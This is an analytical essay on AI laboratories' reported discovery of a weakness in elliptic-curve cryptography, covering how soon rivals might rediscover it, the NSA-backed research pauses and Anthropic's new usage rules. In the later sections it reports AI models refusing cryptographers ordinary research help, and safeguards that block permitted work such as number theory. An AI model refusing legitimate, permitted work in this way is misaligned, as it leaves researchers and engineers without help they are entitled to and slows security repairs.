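OpenAI's result is the best clue to how soon others might find the weakness. If OpenAI found it without knowing about Anthropic's work, a second well-equipped laboratory may have needed only one or two months. An embargo works badly when rediscovery is that fast. However, the joint statement describes separate discoveries, while the New York Times reported that OpenAI reproduced Anthropic's result. Knowing that the weakness existed, even without knowing the method, would have made OpenAI's task easier.

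Other laboratories may need longer because their models are less capable. The estimates below count from October 2026, when Anthropic reportedly already had the result.

| Estimated lag of Chinese models | Who made or reported the estimate | When they might find the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | A Reuters source, citing others' estimates | January 2027 |
| 6 to 9 months | Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor | April to July 2027 |
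| About 12 months | Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI | October 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems by the end of June 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Under the 90-day estimate, even they would finish up to six months too late, and federal agencies with deadlines in 2030 would be far behind. But a lag between models is only a rough guide, since a laboratory with a weaker model could find the weakness early with a good idea or more computing power.

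The NSA might also have known about the weakness already. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the agency left 256-bit curves off its approved list in 2015 because it knew. The agency could equally have wanted a larger safety margin, and Whitehouse described the discovery as new. Only people with access to classified information can settle the question. If Wang is right, the agency has been able to exploit the weakness for a decade, and a rival might have found it too.

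### The arguments over pausing research

The NSA denies that it is "slowing down advances in technology" and says it is working with the laboratories to defend against a shared threat while advancing research that improves national security. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), the agency described its aim as protecting the companies' research and staff from foreign spies. Axios, citing intelligence officials, reported a fear that China could steal the laboratories' work on breaking encryption. The NSA's quoted reply doesn't make clear whether the agency asked for the pauses.

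Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that cryptography was a huge national security issue, and that the government was right to decide how the work is done and who sees the results. He also pointed out that designers of new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks often work on older algorithms too. This is a good argument for security around cryptography research, but it also means that a ban on finding attacks would make it harder to design replacements.

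OpenAI and Anthropic took a less restrictive position in their joint statement. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. While defending their own research, they also promised to stop their models from helping customers develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

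Goldwasser welcomes cooperation with security agencies and accepts that defenders may need time before publication, but she wants the research itself to continue without slowing. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, reaches a similar conclusion and uses the Clipper chip and Dual_EC_DRBG to argue that secret government control has itself weakened security. Those cases are a good reason not to give one intelligence agency the final decision, but they don't show that publishing an attack on elliptic curves would be safe. Castro also favours responsible disclosure.

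Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, accepts that the government should decide whether to pause the research, and thinks a pause could delay the danger by a few months to a year or two. During that time, nobody at the leading American laboratories would know what else a foreign rival was about to break. General AI progress would also continue, so the laboratories could find many weaknesses quickly once they resumed. Mowshowitz would still accept a pause if the consequences of a discovery were bad enough, but argues that only slower AI development could delay the danger for much longer.

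Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". Carter makes the same point about foreign models and adds that adversaries are unlikely to warn anyone when they find a weakness. If American research stops, defenders may no longer get warnings like the December disclosure.

The theft argument deserves more weight than some critics give it. Mowshowitz notes that breaking encryption took a tiny fraction of the effort spent on the models, so a thief who stole a model could repeat the research. But a mathematical attack could be easier to steal than a model, because a model is an enormous file and the attack might fit on a few pages or in somebody's memory. Laboratories that can protect their models may still be unable to protect a finding that dozens of people know.

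#### Where a pause helps and where it hurts

Much of the disagreement is about whether another discovery would change what defenders do. Suppose that a foreign laboratory would find the next weakness unaided in nine months, and that replacing the affected cryptography will take 12 months from today. Suppose also that if American researchers find the weakness now, there is a one-in-four chance that somebody steals it immediately.

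| Where the next weakness is | Expected exposure if American research continues | Expected exposure if it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Old cryptography that defenders are already replacing | 5.25 months | 3 months |
| The post-quantum standards that replace it | 5.25 months | At least 12 months |

In the first case, defenders have already started a replacement, so a new discovery helps them little and can be stolen. If research continues, users are exposed for 12 months after a theft and 3 months otherwise, an average of 5.25 months when weighted by the chance of theft. A pause avoids the theft. In the second case, defenders are unknowingly moving to something weak. If research pauses, they can't start a replacement until somebody notices the foreign attack, and then they need another 12 months.

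These figures are invented, and the first row depends on defenders working at full speed. If they aren't, a second alarming discovery could still hurry them. The difference between the rows is less sensitive to the numbers. It favours pausing research on elliptic curves and RSA while continuing to test the post-quantum standards. The pauses Reuters reported seem broader, since they cover AI-powered cryptography research in general.

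### Limits on outside researchers

On 8 December Anthropic announced rules that also went further. Its usage policy now forbids customers from using Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The safeguards cover attacks on post-quantum standards and apply even to security professionals in Anthropic's verification programme. The company acknowledged that the safeguards might block some permitted work, including research in number theory and the design of new cryptography.

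Anthropic expected the rules to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model. This figure is a poor measure of the effect on research. Cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers, so a rule could stop most of their work with AI and still affect very few sessions.

Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, says that AI models are already refusing his colleagues ordinary research help that the models would have given weeks earlier. Engineers also need AI to identify vulnerable systems and compare replacements, so badly designed safeguards could slow the repairs urged in the December warning. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that universities and start-ups can't get. Some cryptographers might then leave for Europe, or join AI laboratories and publish less, so that they can use the best tools.

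Clearances would cause a related problem because AI companies employ many foreign experts. One source in Geo News warned that the government could classify these experts' own work and bar them from reading it. The industry would then lose reviewers when it most needed people to check the new standards. On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that the government might reserve some dangerous capabilities, including breaking encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that many companies and independent experts oppose research controls.

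Letting the NSA see findings first need not be so damaging. The voluntary review of 1981 gave the agency a similar chance to object, but authors could publish anyway. The new proposal is more worrying if the agency can hold a finding indefinitely, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian argues that the government's existing process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. A workable rule would also send each finding to NIST and set a deadline for telling the affected defenders.

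Anthropic could also replace its blanket limit with controlled access. It already verifies security professionals, and it could extend that programme to academic cryptographers. Those researchers could then use a capable model to test the post-quantum standards, as Anthropic did with HAWK in the summer, and report any weakness before most of the internet depends on those standards.
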